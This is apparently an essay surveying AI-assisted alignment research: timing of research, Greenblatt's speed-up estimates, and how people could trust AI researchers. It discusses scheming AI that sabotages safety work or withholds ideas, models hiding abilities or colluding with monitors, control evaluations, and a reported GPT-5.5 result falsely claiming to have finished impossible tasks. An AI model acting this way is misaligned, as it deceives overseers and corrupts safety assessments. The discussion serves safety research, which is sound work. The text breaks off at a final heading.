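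Nobody seems to know which of these is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues say it isn't obvious how human researchers, AI capabilities and computing power for experiments combine, because people poorly understand the returns to intelligence and how humans and AI systems differ. They also report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research was inconclusive. All this concerns capabilities research, where progress is usually easier to measure, so the uncertainty about alignment is probably greater.

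### Which research fits which model?

The additive model is most likely to fit work with a measurable target. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied did this kind of work, and their best training methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained. If AI can search for such methods in bulk, a person who spends a year on another search is mostly adding more methods of the same kind. However, people had already decided which alignment failures mattered and built benchmarks for them. Someone who designs a better benchmark may improve every search that uses it, which is closer to the multiplicative model.

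Some work fits the additive model but is much harder to speed up. In March 2026, Africa predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work within six to twelve months. He expected far less help with formalisation (turning a vague concern into a precise question), where he guessed at roughly a twofold improvement, with no big jump within eighteen months. If AI makes formalisation only twice as fast, a year spent on it now saves six months later, while a year spent on work that AI makes 100 times faster saves less than four days. So an uneven speed-up can change which project is best even if AI labour is simply added to human labour.

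Formalisation may also make later work more productive. One of Africa's examples is defining deceptive alignment (in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims) precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. A good definition would improve every later experiment that relied on it, though a bad one could misdirect them all. Africa also warns that better ways of checking claims about alignment could suddenly make formalisation much easier to automate. A researcher who had chosen formalisation because AI was slow at it would then have less reason to work on it.

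Choosing and judging research fits the multiplicative model best, at least at first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes an early stage of automation in which AI systems run fairly open-ended projects while people set the targets, choose the broad directions and decide what the combined evidence shows about safety. The paper calls steering a body of research a fuzzy task, one with no clear, checkable standard of success, and says that people are systematically bad at judging how well someone has done it. Anything that made them better at this would improve a lot of later work. At a later stage, AI systems propose whole new approaches, and people act more like a funder reviewing the results of its grants. Their judgement would still affect which work goes ahead, but probably less directly.

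A few projects could turn a problem that AI would speed up only a little into one that it would speed up a lot. One reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommends working now on problems that a few years of effort could change in this way, and gives the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work as an example. Suppose a problem would take people ten more years, and AI could only halve that to five. If two years of work now made a 100-fold speed-up possible, AI could finish the problem in about five weeks, saving 4.9 years. Spending those two years on the problem directly would leave eight years of work, or four with AI, saving one year. Trying to make the problem easier for AI therefore saves more time on average if it has more than about a one in five chance of success, even if it solves no part of the problem itself.

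## Which research is better left until AI can help?

Researchers can't save their time for later, so leaving a project until AI can help means doing other work first. One researcher who works on automating AI safety research gives the example of a large, engineering-heavy project that would take seven months today. Someone could instead write a detailed plan for it, finish ten small projects in six months, and then complete the large one in two more months with help from AI agents. This would take a month longer but produce eleven finished projects instead of one.

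These numbers hold only if the agents arrive on schedule and nobody needs the large project sooner. Much of the case for waiting depends on the same two conditions. Other reasons to put off research have nothing to do with AI help and are worth considering separately.

### Ord on early and late work

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later learn that another risk, or another part of the same risk, was more important. She might also find that mainstream researchers would have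 done the work anyway, or that working on regulation would have been better.

Ord also gives reasons for doing some work early. Course setting, which means working out what the whole effort should aim at, is more useful the sooner it happens, because more of the later work benefits. The same goes for self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better. Another reason is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred extra hours later, though he warns that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning that its stages have to be done in order. He was least certain about this last reason, since the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

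He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, but that early work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. He accepted that some early research could show whether a risk is credible, give the subject academic standing or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract, but he counted these as further ways of setting direction or growing.

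Ord's "less than a tenth" reflects four worries about early work, and automation adds to only two of them, that somebody would have done the work anyway and that later tools would have made it easier. The other two are that researchers may work on the wrong risk, or on the right risk in the wrong way, which wastes effort whether people or AI systems finish the job. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much automation devalues today's research. Only the two worries that automation adds to count against the same-either-way claim.

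His guess is also dated. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050, so he expected most of the risk from AI to be about 25 to 35 years away. Researchers who can run experiments on AI agents today can foresee much more than he could, at least about the next few generations of systems.

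### Cotton-Barratt's hedge

After Ord wrote the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to him that early research is also a hedge against the danger coming early. Nobody knows when the danger will come. If the amount of work done each year keeps growing, people will have done relatively little to prevent a danger that comes early. And if each extra unit of work helps less than the one before, each unit done by then will matter more than it would if the danger came later.

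An invented example shows how strong this can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger comes in five years, after 1,000 researcher-years of work, and an 80% chance that it comes much later, after 10,000. Suppose also that the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total, so that it is worth 1 if the danger comes late and 10 if it comes early. A year of work now helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. A year of work done after the first five years has an expected value of only 0.8, because it is too late to help if the danger comes early.

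Nearsightedness makes research done now worth less than 2.8. If that research were only a tenth as useful as well-aimed research, it would be worth 0.28, and waiting would be better. But a tenth seems too low for a danger five years away, which researchers can already see fairly well. If today's research keeps half its value when the danger comes early and a tenth when it comes late, the research is worth 1.08, slightly more than waiting. So the hedge mostly supports research that would be useful if dangerous systems came soon and looked much like current ones, and gives little support to research aimed at systems nobody can yet describe.

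AIs that can do research would strengthen the case for hedging against early danger, because they could increase the amount of later work far more than hiring could. One more year of human work hardly matters if these AIs arrive well before the danger, but human work will be scarce and valuable if the danger comes first. The leverage argument made a similar point but ignored the futures in which AI does the research, while Cotton-Barratt's version includes them and gives them less weight.

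### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord returns to the question of timing. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. Because well-informed people disagree so much, he thinks everyone should have a similarly wide range and plan for all of it rather than for a single year.

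He strongly recommends that governments and universities hedge against transformative AI arriving early, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone further and started betting on it. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the prospect of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. Slow projects have another disadvantage, because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. Given all this, he guesses that an option that would otherwise be someone's best, but takes five to ten years to produce results, will still be her best about half the time.

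Not every slow project should be dropped, but some can lose their value long before transformative AI arrives. Suppose a five-year project consists of thousands of similar experiments, and AI learns to run such experiments in year two. The researcher still has time to finish, but she has spent two years on work that would now take a few weeks. A book about risk doesn't face quite the same problem, because its effect depends on people reading it and changing their minds over several years. For experiments, the most important date is when AI can do them, which may be much sooner than 2038.

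Ord also expects the world to be less familiar the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. If it arrives in 2035, the core technology and the leading companies may have changed, so he is less keen on approaches tailored to the present. A method that works only because of a quirk of current models is a poor choice if transformative AI is far off, even if no AI ever helps with the research.

### Jenner's doubts about his own research

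Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, worried that it was the wrong time for his own experiments in interpretability and in mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a model for signs that it is producing an output for unusual reasons. He thought a lot of the work seemed well suited to at least partial automation, and he found it quite plausible that people wouldn't strictly need it to use the early AGI systems that could automate it. If both are true, he said, that is a good argument for doing the work once AI can speed it up a lot more.

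Research is better left until AI can help only if AI will do it faster and nobody needs the results before then. AI may soon be able to write excellent software for spotting suspicious behaviour by AI agents, but a laboratory that wants to rely on agents sooner can't wait for it. People may be able to use early systems safely without a theory of superintelligent decision-making, but waiting would gain little if AI will be no faster at producing one.

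It is easiest to forecast what AI will be able to do on tasks whose results people can check with little effort. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that when software engineering tasks are easy to check, companies can train their models on them and measure the improvement. The models can also keep working on such a task for a long time, because they can find and fix their own mistakes. These advantages would extend to an interpretability experiment with a clear score, but probably not to deciding whether the score measures real understanding.

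Jenner suggested two kinds of work instead. One is developing less speculative techniques for using early AGI systems safely, such as control evaluations, which test whether a laboratory's safeguards would hold even if its model were trying to get around them. The other is research that people will need in order to align later systems, but that early AI is less likely to speed up. Ideally, this research would be hard to automate safely, but once people had done it, AI could safely do a lot more.

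Jenner gives the example of interpretability, where it may be hard to use AI to work out what should count as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. One answer is causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by replacing the internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model still performs the same. Once people have a standard like this, they can safely use AI to search for explanations that meet it. If Jenner is right, people who want a great deal of interpretability research should for now spend less time searching for explanations and more time defining what makes one good.

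He cautioned that conceptual research is hard to do without experiments, so people may need to run some now even if AI could run them better later. He added that these would presumably be quite different from experiments run mainly for their results. For instance, someone trying to define a good explanation might study three small models closely, while someone trying to explain models would want to cover as many as possible.

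He also didn't much trust his own forecasts of what AI will automate early. He thought the field should perhaps keep a mix of projects that isn't extremely different from the one it would choose if it ignored automation. But people can probably still partly predict which work AI will take over first, so he thought the mix should shift somewhat.

This is an exception to the claim that researchers should work on the same things either way. If people were going to finish all the research, a large programme of interpretability experiments might be the best thing Jenner could do. If AI is going to do much of it, he may do better to work on definitions or control. His doubts about forecasting weaken this exception but don't remove it. They give the field a reason to hedge across projects, but an individual can usually take on only one or two, and a researcher who thinks AI will probably do hers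 soon should look hard at the alternatives.

### What Africa would fund

Africa makes bolder forecasts of automation than Jenner and draws a firmer conclusion. In a March 2026 note, he recommends that grants and academic funding go to open-ended technical work and formalisation, not to carrying out tasks that are already specified. He thinks his own team should concentrate on formalisation and strategic judgement, and build tools to take over its routine work.

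He expects AI to automate a task faster if people can specify it well, check the result easily and get quick feedback, if there is a lot of training data, and if the task doesn't combine many fields. Training an interpretability tool with given settings on one layer of a model meets nearly all of these conditions, while judging what evidence would show that a model isn't scheming fails most of them.

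He also gives a reason that has little to do with the speed of AI. Three of the five research agendas he was considering explicitly stated that they had not yet found the right precise questions. More staff to run experiments would not help them much, so to that extent his advice would hold even if AI never ran an experiment. Automation makes the advice more urgent, because when a plan takes less effort to carry out, the result depends more on which plan is chosen.

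The recommendation is weaker where there is less evidence. Africa found almost no benchmarks for formalisation, and calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!" He has low confidence in his advice to hire many people with good research taste. One person told him that people might have no better ideas than AI by the end of 2026, though he considers this highly speculative. He also raises the possibility that taste is only reasoning and search, in which case AI could become good at it quite suddenly. A funder who had moved everything into human judgement would then have made the same mistake as one who had paid for too many experiments.

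Africa tentatively estimates that AI will automate well-specified mathematical theory about six to twelve months later than machine learning experiments, so people funding theory should expect to need human researchers for longer. But a lag of a year at most is a small reason to choose theory over experiments, because AI could still do such work for most of a three-year project.

The wait for routine technical work is also short, since he forecast that AI would almost fully automate it by March 2027. Delaying an experiment by a few months does much less harm than delaying it by the decades Ord had in mind, and if the forecast is wrong, people can still run the experiment themselves. The exception is work that a laboratory needs during those months. Africa's examples of specified work include implementing a control protocol, which is the kind of thing Jenner would want ready early.

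### DiGiovanni's consistency argument

People have long used the prospect of AI help to put off work on other problems. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, Anthony DiGiovanni responds to people who would leave s-risk research to aligned AI. These people also argue that if alignment goes badly, there is little hope of influencing the future anyway.

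DiGiovanni replies that alignment researchers plan to delegate their own work too, arguably including the hardest parts. He finds it plausible that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to make their products useful. He also finds it plausible that models that only make predictions and don't act on goals of their own could help with harder alignment problems, with very little risk of an AI takeover. If so, AI would make a lot of today's alignment research obsolete too, and people should discount it for the same reason.

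The obvious reply, that alignment has to come first, is right only about the alignment research that people need before they can delegate safely. They can leave s-risk research to a trustworthy AI, but they can't leave it to a trustworthy AI to make the first trustworthy AI. A great deal of alignment research, however, is about problems that would come up later, and the reply gives no special reason to do that research now. The consistency argument therefore leads to much the same conclusion as Jenner's worry. Whether research can wait depends on whether people need the result before they can use AI researchers, not on whether it belongs to alignment or to some other field.

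DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that people should put everything off, because he thinks several reasons for doing alignment research early also apply to s-risks. One is that if people use each generation of AI to align the next, a mistake in the starting conditions could carry through the whole sequence. An AI system's tendency to get into destructive conflicts may depend on how it makes decisions and what it assumes about others, as well as on its values, so getting the values right might not be enough. Research on those starting conditions would be very hard to do afterwards.

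He would probably still say that alignment research is more likely to make a difference to misalignment than s-risk research is to s-risks, but he thinks people overstate the gap. He also mentions reducing the race between AI laboratories, a task that seems hard to leave to AI at all. This gives people outside technical research a further reason not to wait, since AI can't do the work later if the race has already determined how much time there is.

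### What waiting costs

The case for delaying research is strongest if AI help will arrive suddenly, work immediately and be nearly free, but laboratories would need time to put it to use. Someone trying to build automated safety research outside the large laboratories guessed that setting up the infrastructure to use even current models could take more than two years. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI can already be used for safety work and that doing so should already be a priority. A group that waits for AI to do its research may also delay learning how to use AI.

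Researchers who wait also miss the practice of doing the work by hand. Someone replied to Jenner's worry that this practice might provide useful intuitions for automating the work. Jenner agreed, but thought that gaining those intuitions would also call for different work from research done for its own sake. For example, someone who wants to learn how to automate experiments might run a few each of many kinds and record where each one went wrong.

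Some safety researchers even defend early experiments that tell them very little. They expect most of the real work to happen in the short period between training the first truly dangerous model and using it inside the company. Researchers' time would then be so scarce that it would be worth spending months now to save days, or even hours, later. Today's experiments use poor stand-ins for the dangerous model, but they produce reusable tools, a rough idea of which techniques to try first, and some knowledge of who is good at what.

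A critic answered that poor stand-ins can do harm, because people may enter that period with confident but mistaken ideas instead of none. Readers tend to give a bad experiment more weight than it deserves. This seems a fair objection to relying on the results, but less of an objection to building the tools, which would work just as well if the results were wrong.

The most concrete estimate of what AI help might add comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In January 2025 he considered whether AI companies could make high-assurance safety cases, which are structured arguments that their systems are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He set the acceptable total risk at 0.25% over a company's lifetime. He gave the companies less than a 20% chance of success if AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work arrived within four years. Because four years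 is so short, he estimated how much time the AI systems available before then might effectively add.

He measures those systems by how much they speed up labour. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he calls a system a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times faster. The definition allows employees a reasonable time, such as six months, to learn to use the system. He said that, quite optimistically, there might be a year with 3x AIs and a year with 10x AIs before the expert-beating systems arrive. He supposed that safety research might lose half the benefit to slow adoption, the burden of safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up this kind of work.

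| Period | Years of labour at today's pace | Extra years | Extra years after losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year with 3x AIs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One year with 10x AIs | 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 5.5 |

Greenblatt puts the total at six additional effective years, five of them from the 10x AIs, so he seems to have rounded up. Several of his assumptions are generous. He expects the 10x AIs to come less than a year before the expert-beating ones. If the gap were only six months, the 10x AIs would add about two and a quarter years instead of four and a half.

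A shortage of computing power could reduce the total further, because faster labour doesn't speed up experiments proportionally if researchers are waiting for computers. For capabilities research, Greenblatt suggests the square root of the labour speed-up as a reasonable first guess at the overall speed-up. If the same were true of safety research, 3x AIs would make it about 1.7 times as fast and 10x AIs about 3.2 times. The two years would then add 2.9 years, or about 1.4 after subtracting the half that is lost.

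On Greenblatt's figures, a year with 10x AIs is worth 5.5 years at today's pace, so a postponed year of work would take a little over two months. In the additive model with a 100-fold speed-up, it would take less than four days. Two months is still a good saving, but they would come out of the busiest year the field has ever had, when everyone else's postponed projects would need the same people and computers. On these figures, the field can't put off most of its work, even though a single researcher can safely put off one project.

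The estimate covers only the period before AI beats top experts. Greenblatt thinks very large speed-ups might be possible after that, because such systems could replace virtually all human intellectual work. Research that nobody needs until then could therefore get much more than six years' worth of help by waiting. This also matters for Nesov's defence of research that would take people alone decades, since most of the help for it would probably have to come from those later systems.

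Most of the six years also depend on whether people can trust the 10x AIs. Before people can use them for important safety research, they need good reason to think the AIs won't sabotage it, and Greenblatt thought it might be hard to make a strong case for this. If nobody could, the two years of AI help would add only the one year from the 3x AIs. Research that lets people trust the 10x AIs is therefore worth up to four and a half of the extra years, and it is the one kind of research that people can't leave to the 10x AIs.

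## What has to be ready before AI can be trusted with the research?

People trust research because they have checked it, because they trust whoever produced it, or both. Carlsmith builds much of his 2025 analysis of automated alignment research on this distinction. Someone judging a string theory textbook can evaluate the output by trying to follow the physics, or evaluate the process by asking who wrote and reviewed it.

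### Judging the output and judging the process

The two kinds of evidence affect each other. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a long, consistent alibi, partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a manager reviewing code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee hid on purpose. Her review can still be good enough if she has reason to think he isn't hiding any.

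Without the good faith that researchers can usually assume in a human colleague, they would have to check an AI's output much more thoroughly.

One way to check output more thoroughly is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they would struggle to judge alone. They might split a paper into claims small enough to check, or have two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge. Carlsmith thinks nobody knows the limits of this approach. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new string theory, however finely the task was divided. But at this stage people only need to judge research at the level of top human experts, which should be a good deal easier than judging superhuman research.

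To judge the process, people need to use an AI's behavior on work they can check to predict its behavior on work they can't. Suppose physicists can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1, see how it does on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3. A scheming AI could defeat this test by doing well wherever people can check. One critic pointed out that the method could also fail without scheming. If the training has taught the AI to produce answers that look right to graders, it will do well on level 2, where the graders are reliable, and then fail on level 3. Carlsmith also suggests looking at the AI's reasoning and internal workings, which might show what it is trying to do.

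### Why experiments are easier to judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest to judge is what he calls "number-go-up" research, which includes a lot of capabilities research, because people only have to check whether a score improved. Normal science may not have a single score, but researchers can check whether a hypothesis fits the data and test its predictions. He includes mathematics in this category because people are good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle a question by the time people need an answer. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the far future, where disagreements tend to last.

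How people can check an idea matters, regardless of how much thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it. Alignment experiments are in some ways easier than experiments in biology or physics, because researchers can run them at computer speed and examine any part of the model.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. He had found two conflicting figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both. He concluded that one figure rested on the mistaken assumption that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it leaves the gap between two cells. Carlsmith replied that an experiment can probably test this explanation once somebody suggests it. The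 commenter answered that people can check a flaw an AI points out, but they can't easily check an AI's claim that a paper has no flaws. This seems a serious problem for safety research, where people most need to know that nobody has missed anything.

The empirical work that Carlsmith hopes to automate includes testing ways of judging conceptual research. For example, AI systems could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them at first can find them with AI assistance. They could also have a model forecast events that happened after its training data ends. These tasks differ from deciding whether a safety argument holds, so success would be only indirect evidence that the methods work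 for safety arguments.

He is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers as good as top experts without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which wouldn't necessarily require doing much physics first. If he is wrong, people may need AI help with those advances before they have AIs good enough to provide it. A commenter on *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* has a related fear that people who automate only the empirical work will set off AI self-improvement without a theory that still holds for superintelligence.

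Carlsmith's plan also makes it harder to choose a preparatory project, because many tests of oversight methods are experiments with a clear score, and AI may soon be able to run those in bulk. If so, the reasoning that made Jenner doubt his own interpretability experiments implies that researchers should spend their time designing the tests and deciding what counts as passing, and run only as many as they need to get the design right.

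### What better judgement wouldn't fix

Scheming makes all of this harder. Reviewers in physics or biology have rarely had to deal with colleagues who were trying to make the whole project fail, so their good record is weak evidence that they would catch deliberate sabotage. A scheming AI could also hold back good ideas, which nobody could detect by checking the work it hands in.

Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first AI systems able to do the research might not scheme, which he finds plausible if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they would scheme by default, people might be able to detect and prevent it. People could also get useful work out of scheming systems by checking the work very carefully and restricting what the systems can do. He finds this last option frightening, and thinks people should rely on it only until they have enough research to rule out scheming.

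The other failures he describes are more mundane, but he takes them very seriously and admits he has no clever answer to them. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. Getting an AI to do a particular job well also takes a lot of tedious practical work, such as building software around the model and fixing problems in its training. Even if AIs could do good alignment research, companies might not give them enough computing power, or enough time before building something more dangerous.

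A researcher can collect examples of good work or build the software herself. She has much less influence over how much time and computing power a company sets aside, which depends mainly on its leaders and on governments.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong without sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), considers a series of AI agents, each of which helps people do the alignment research for the next. It leaves aside the case where the agents doing the research are scheming. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, people deploy that agent, and it helps assess its successor.

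The first agent in the series isn't scheming, so nobody is sabotaging the work. The research might still fail to find a way to align the next agent, but if everyone knew it had failed, they could decide not to deploy that agent. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research could fail while everyone believes it has succeeded.

Fuzzy tasks contrast with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they would struggle to write down the rule they used. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, because neither human reviewers nor an AI trained on their opinions will reliably notice the mistakes.

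A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. One is deciding what indirect measurements, such as honesty tests, show about how the agent would behave when it could do serious harm. Testing this directly would be unsafe because it would mean giving the agent a chance to do that harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

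Extending an example from the paper shows where one bad judgement can lead. Suppose an AI agent tests its successor's honesty in a hundred invented situations, and the successor is honest in nearly all of them. The agent then writes a paper arguing that the successor will be honest elsewhere too. The argument relies on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to play. The reviewers accept the theory and approve the paper. Nine other papers use different methods and also find no sign of scheming, but their conclusions depend on the same theory.

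Someone then has to combine the ten papers. Suppose she initially thinks the successor has a 50% chance of scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor isn't scheming. If she treats the papers as independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and she concludes that the chance of scheming is about 0.1%.

But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would pass all ten tests as easily as any other agent. The odds that the successor is scheming are then 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101 to 1, a probability of about 9%. Another ten papers based on the same theory would lower her mistaken estimate to about one in a million, but the correct figure would still be about 9%.

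All ten papers may have reported their measurements accurately. The mistake was to assume that a result in one setting would carry over to others, and then to treat ten papers that relied on this assumption as ten separate pieces of evidence. If people deploy the successor, it will help assess the next agent, and everyone will trust its work too much.

Individual papers can also be wrong. An agent might put a test in a file with "scheming" in its name, which could let the model taking the test recognize what it is for. A reviewer might not think to look for this mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.

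Human researchers also make plenty of mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. Training AI on human approval will remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they don't. Copies of the same model are likely to have the same blind spots, and they could produce research so quickly that reviewers would have to rush. Eventually, some of their arguments may use concepts that no human can follow.

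The worry about approval is weaker when the feedback comes from an experiment instead of a reviewer, as in the benchmark searches that Chen and colleagues studied. Shared blind spots seem harder to avoid, since they could come from the model's original training data. The paper's direct evidence is less worrying than its argument. For instance, it reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. But people caught those claims, so they don't show that reviewers would miss an error in a safety paper.

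### How the problem grows, and what might help

In the early stages of automation, people still put together the overall assessment, but agents make many smaller judgements that affect what people conclude, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. A person combining the ten papers might well ask what they have in common.

Later, agents may invent their own ways of measuring alignment, and a flaw in one of these would affect every project that used it. Agents may also put together more of the safety assessment. An agent that assumes the persona theory is true would then be combining papers by other agents that assume the same. People could carefully read only the few most important papers, but they would be trusting an agent to choose them.

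Because people can't correct these errors by waiting for a disaster, Bowkis and colleagues think agents must learn to do the difficult fuzzy tasks well. One approach is to train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. For example, researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only about the tests.

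The other approach is scalable oversight. Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Existing methods also have no good way of combining the answers when they all depend on the same assumptions.

Most of the experiments they recommend need a question that is hard to judge but has a known answer. The question could be one that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, or one from a finished research project that the model has never seen. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from such a project and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do. Researchers could also test whether agents can predict groups of events that tend to happen together. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers,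 and a second team would look for them with AI help.

They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Researchers would score these studies by how well a second agent that had seen only them could predict the original research's conclusions. People would then have much less to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

### Automating a procedure and automating research

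Some safety work doesn't need AI to have good judgement about research. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* separates pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also generates and tests new ideas. In 2025 its author thought that many pipelines were ready to automate but was much more sceptical about research. For instance, AI could label thousands of features inside a model once people had worked out how to find them. Inventing a new approach to interpretability would be far harder to automate, partly because the field had no clear way to judge new approaches.

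The author wants people to build pipelines that can use a new model as soon as it is ready. One example is monitoring, where a trusted model watches a more capable one. Developers could prepare tests in advance to check whether a new model is hiding its abilities, is badly misaligned, or would cooperate with a model it was supposed to watch. If it passed, they could start using it immediately. The author also wants safety methods that reliably improve with more computing power, and asks which of them could turn a billion dollars' worth into a predictable gain in safety.

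The author suggests that researchers in some fields should prepare for research automation by spending a meaningful share of their time writing clear project proposals for AI to carry out later, instead of doing the projects themselves. This would work best where many projects can run at once, and less well where each one depends on the last. Researchers would also need measures good enough to let them sort through thousands of results quickly, even if the AI was trying to exploit flaws in those measures.

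The author expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The aim is to be ready a few months or years earlier, so that each system can help make the next one safer. Shah might reply that if the preparation will be obsolete so soon, people should wait until they know what they need. That is a good argument against writing proposals for systems that are still years away, but a less convincing one against building a monitoring pipeline, which could be useful as early as the next model.

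### Would anyone choose these tasks without automation?

UK AISI suggests two more tasks. Its alignment team's research agenda proposes turning alignment ideas into sketches of safety cases, with gaps for other researchers to fill. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for ways to turn conceptual problems into measurable tasks, including for work that people lack the expertise or time to judge.

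We can test the claim that researchers should do the same work whether or not AI will do most alignment research. For each task, we ask whether a researcher who was sure that people would do nearly all the research would still have a good reason to choose it.

| Task | Still worth choosing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and prevent scheming | Yes | A capable AI could scheme whatever its job |
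| Help people judge work beyond their expertise | Yes | People will also want to use AI for difficult medical or engineering work |
| Predict how AI behaves on tasks nobody can check | Yes | Developers need this before they deploy any powerful system |
| Turn conceptual problems into measurable tasks | Yes | Human researchers need to know whether they are making progress |
| Sketch safety cases with gaps to fill | Yes | The sketches help people divide up the work |
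| Learn to combine evidence with shared flaws | Probably | Human safety assessments have this problem too, but with fewer papers |
| Build pipelines for new models | Partly | Every new model needs testing, but not as a future researcher |
| Save notes and failed attempts to train AI | Rarely | A few records would be enough to teach new colleagues |
| Write projects for AI to carry out | No | She would do the best ones herself |
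| Condense large amounts of AI research | No | There wouldn't be enough of it |
| Test whether AI can continue a human project | No | People would be continuing it |
| Test whether reviewers catch errors in AI-written research | No | They would have little of it to review |

The tasks with a "yes" are mostly about whether people can trust an AI system at all, or making alignment research easier for anyone. For these, Christiano seems right that working on alignment is also a way to automate it. The tasks with a "no" are mostly about handing research to AI or dealing with what it produces.

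A researcher can change direction without leaving her field. If she studies debate between AI systems, she might test whether it helps people judge a single medical answer. If she came to expect AI to do most alignment research, she might instead test whether debate helps people weigh a hundred safety papers written by copies of the same model. She would still be working on scalable oversight, with the same colleagues and much of the same code. But a research direction includes the problem as well as the approach, and weighing a hundred papers with shared flaws is a different problem from judging one answer. So the claim that researchers would do the same work either way looks more plausible if we compare only broad fields than if we compare the projects a person might start.

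The tasks marked "no" refute the claim only for a researcher for whom one of them would be the best thing to do if AI took over the research. Some seem unlikely to be anyone's best project for long, because people can write most project proposals shortly before an AI can carry them out, and saving notes takes little time.

Testing human reviewers is a stronger candidate. If they miss simple errors in AI-written safety research, relying on them at the handover would be dangerous even if no AI was scheming, and people would need time to find better ways of checking. But good tests may be hard to design. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper by the same author, describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them and see whether they notice. The author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar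 one might. In the closest existing study, several teams examined a model that someone had tampered with. That tests whether people can find faults in a model, but not in a safety argument.

A researcher who expects AI to do most of the alignment research, and who has a workable design for such a test, could reasonably run it instead of another study of scheming in current models. She would have almost no reason to run it if she expected people to do the research.

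## Is it worth starting research that only AI could finish?

Foundational research is conceptual or mathematical work that humans alone would need decades to make practical. If powerful AI is only a few years away, starting such research makes little sense unless AI later continues it. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should still start it, because they can use an unfinished programme to direct later AI researchers.

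### What a successor could use

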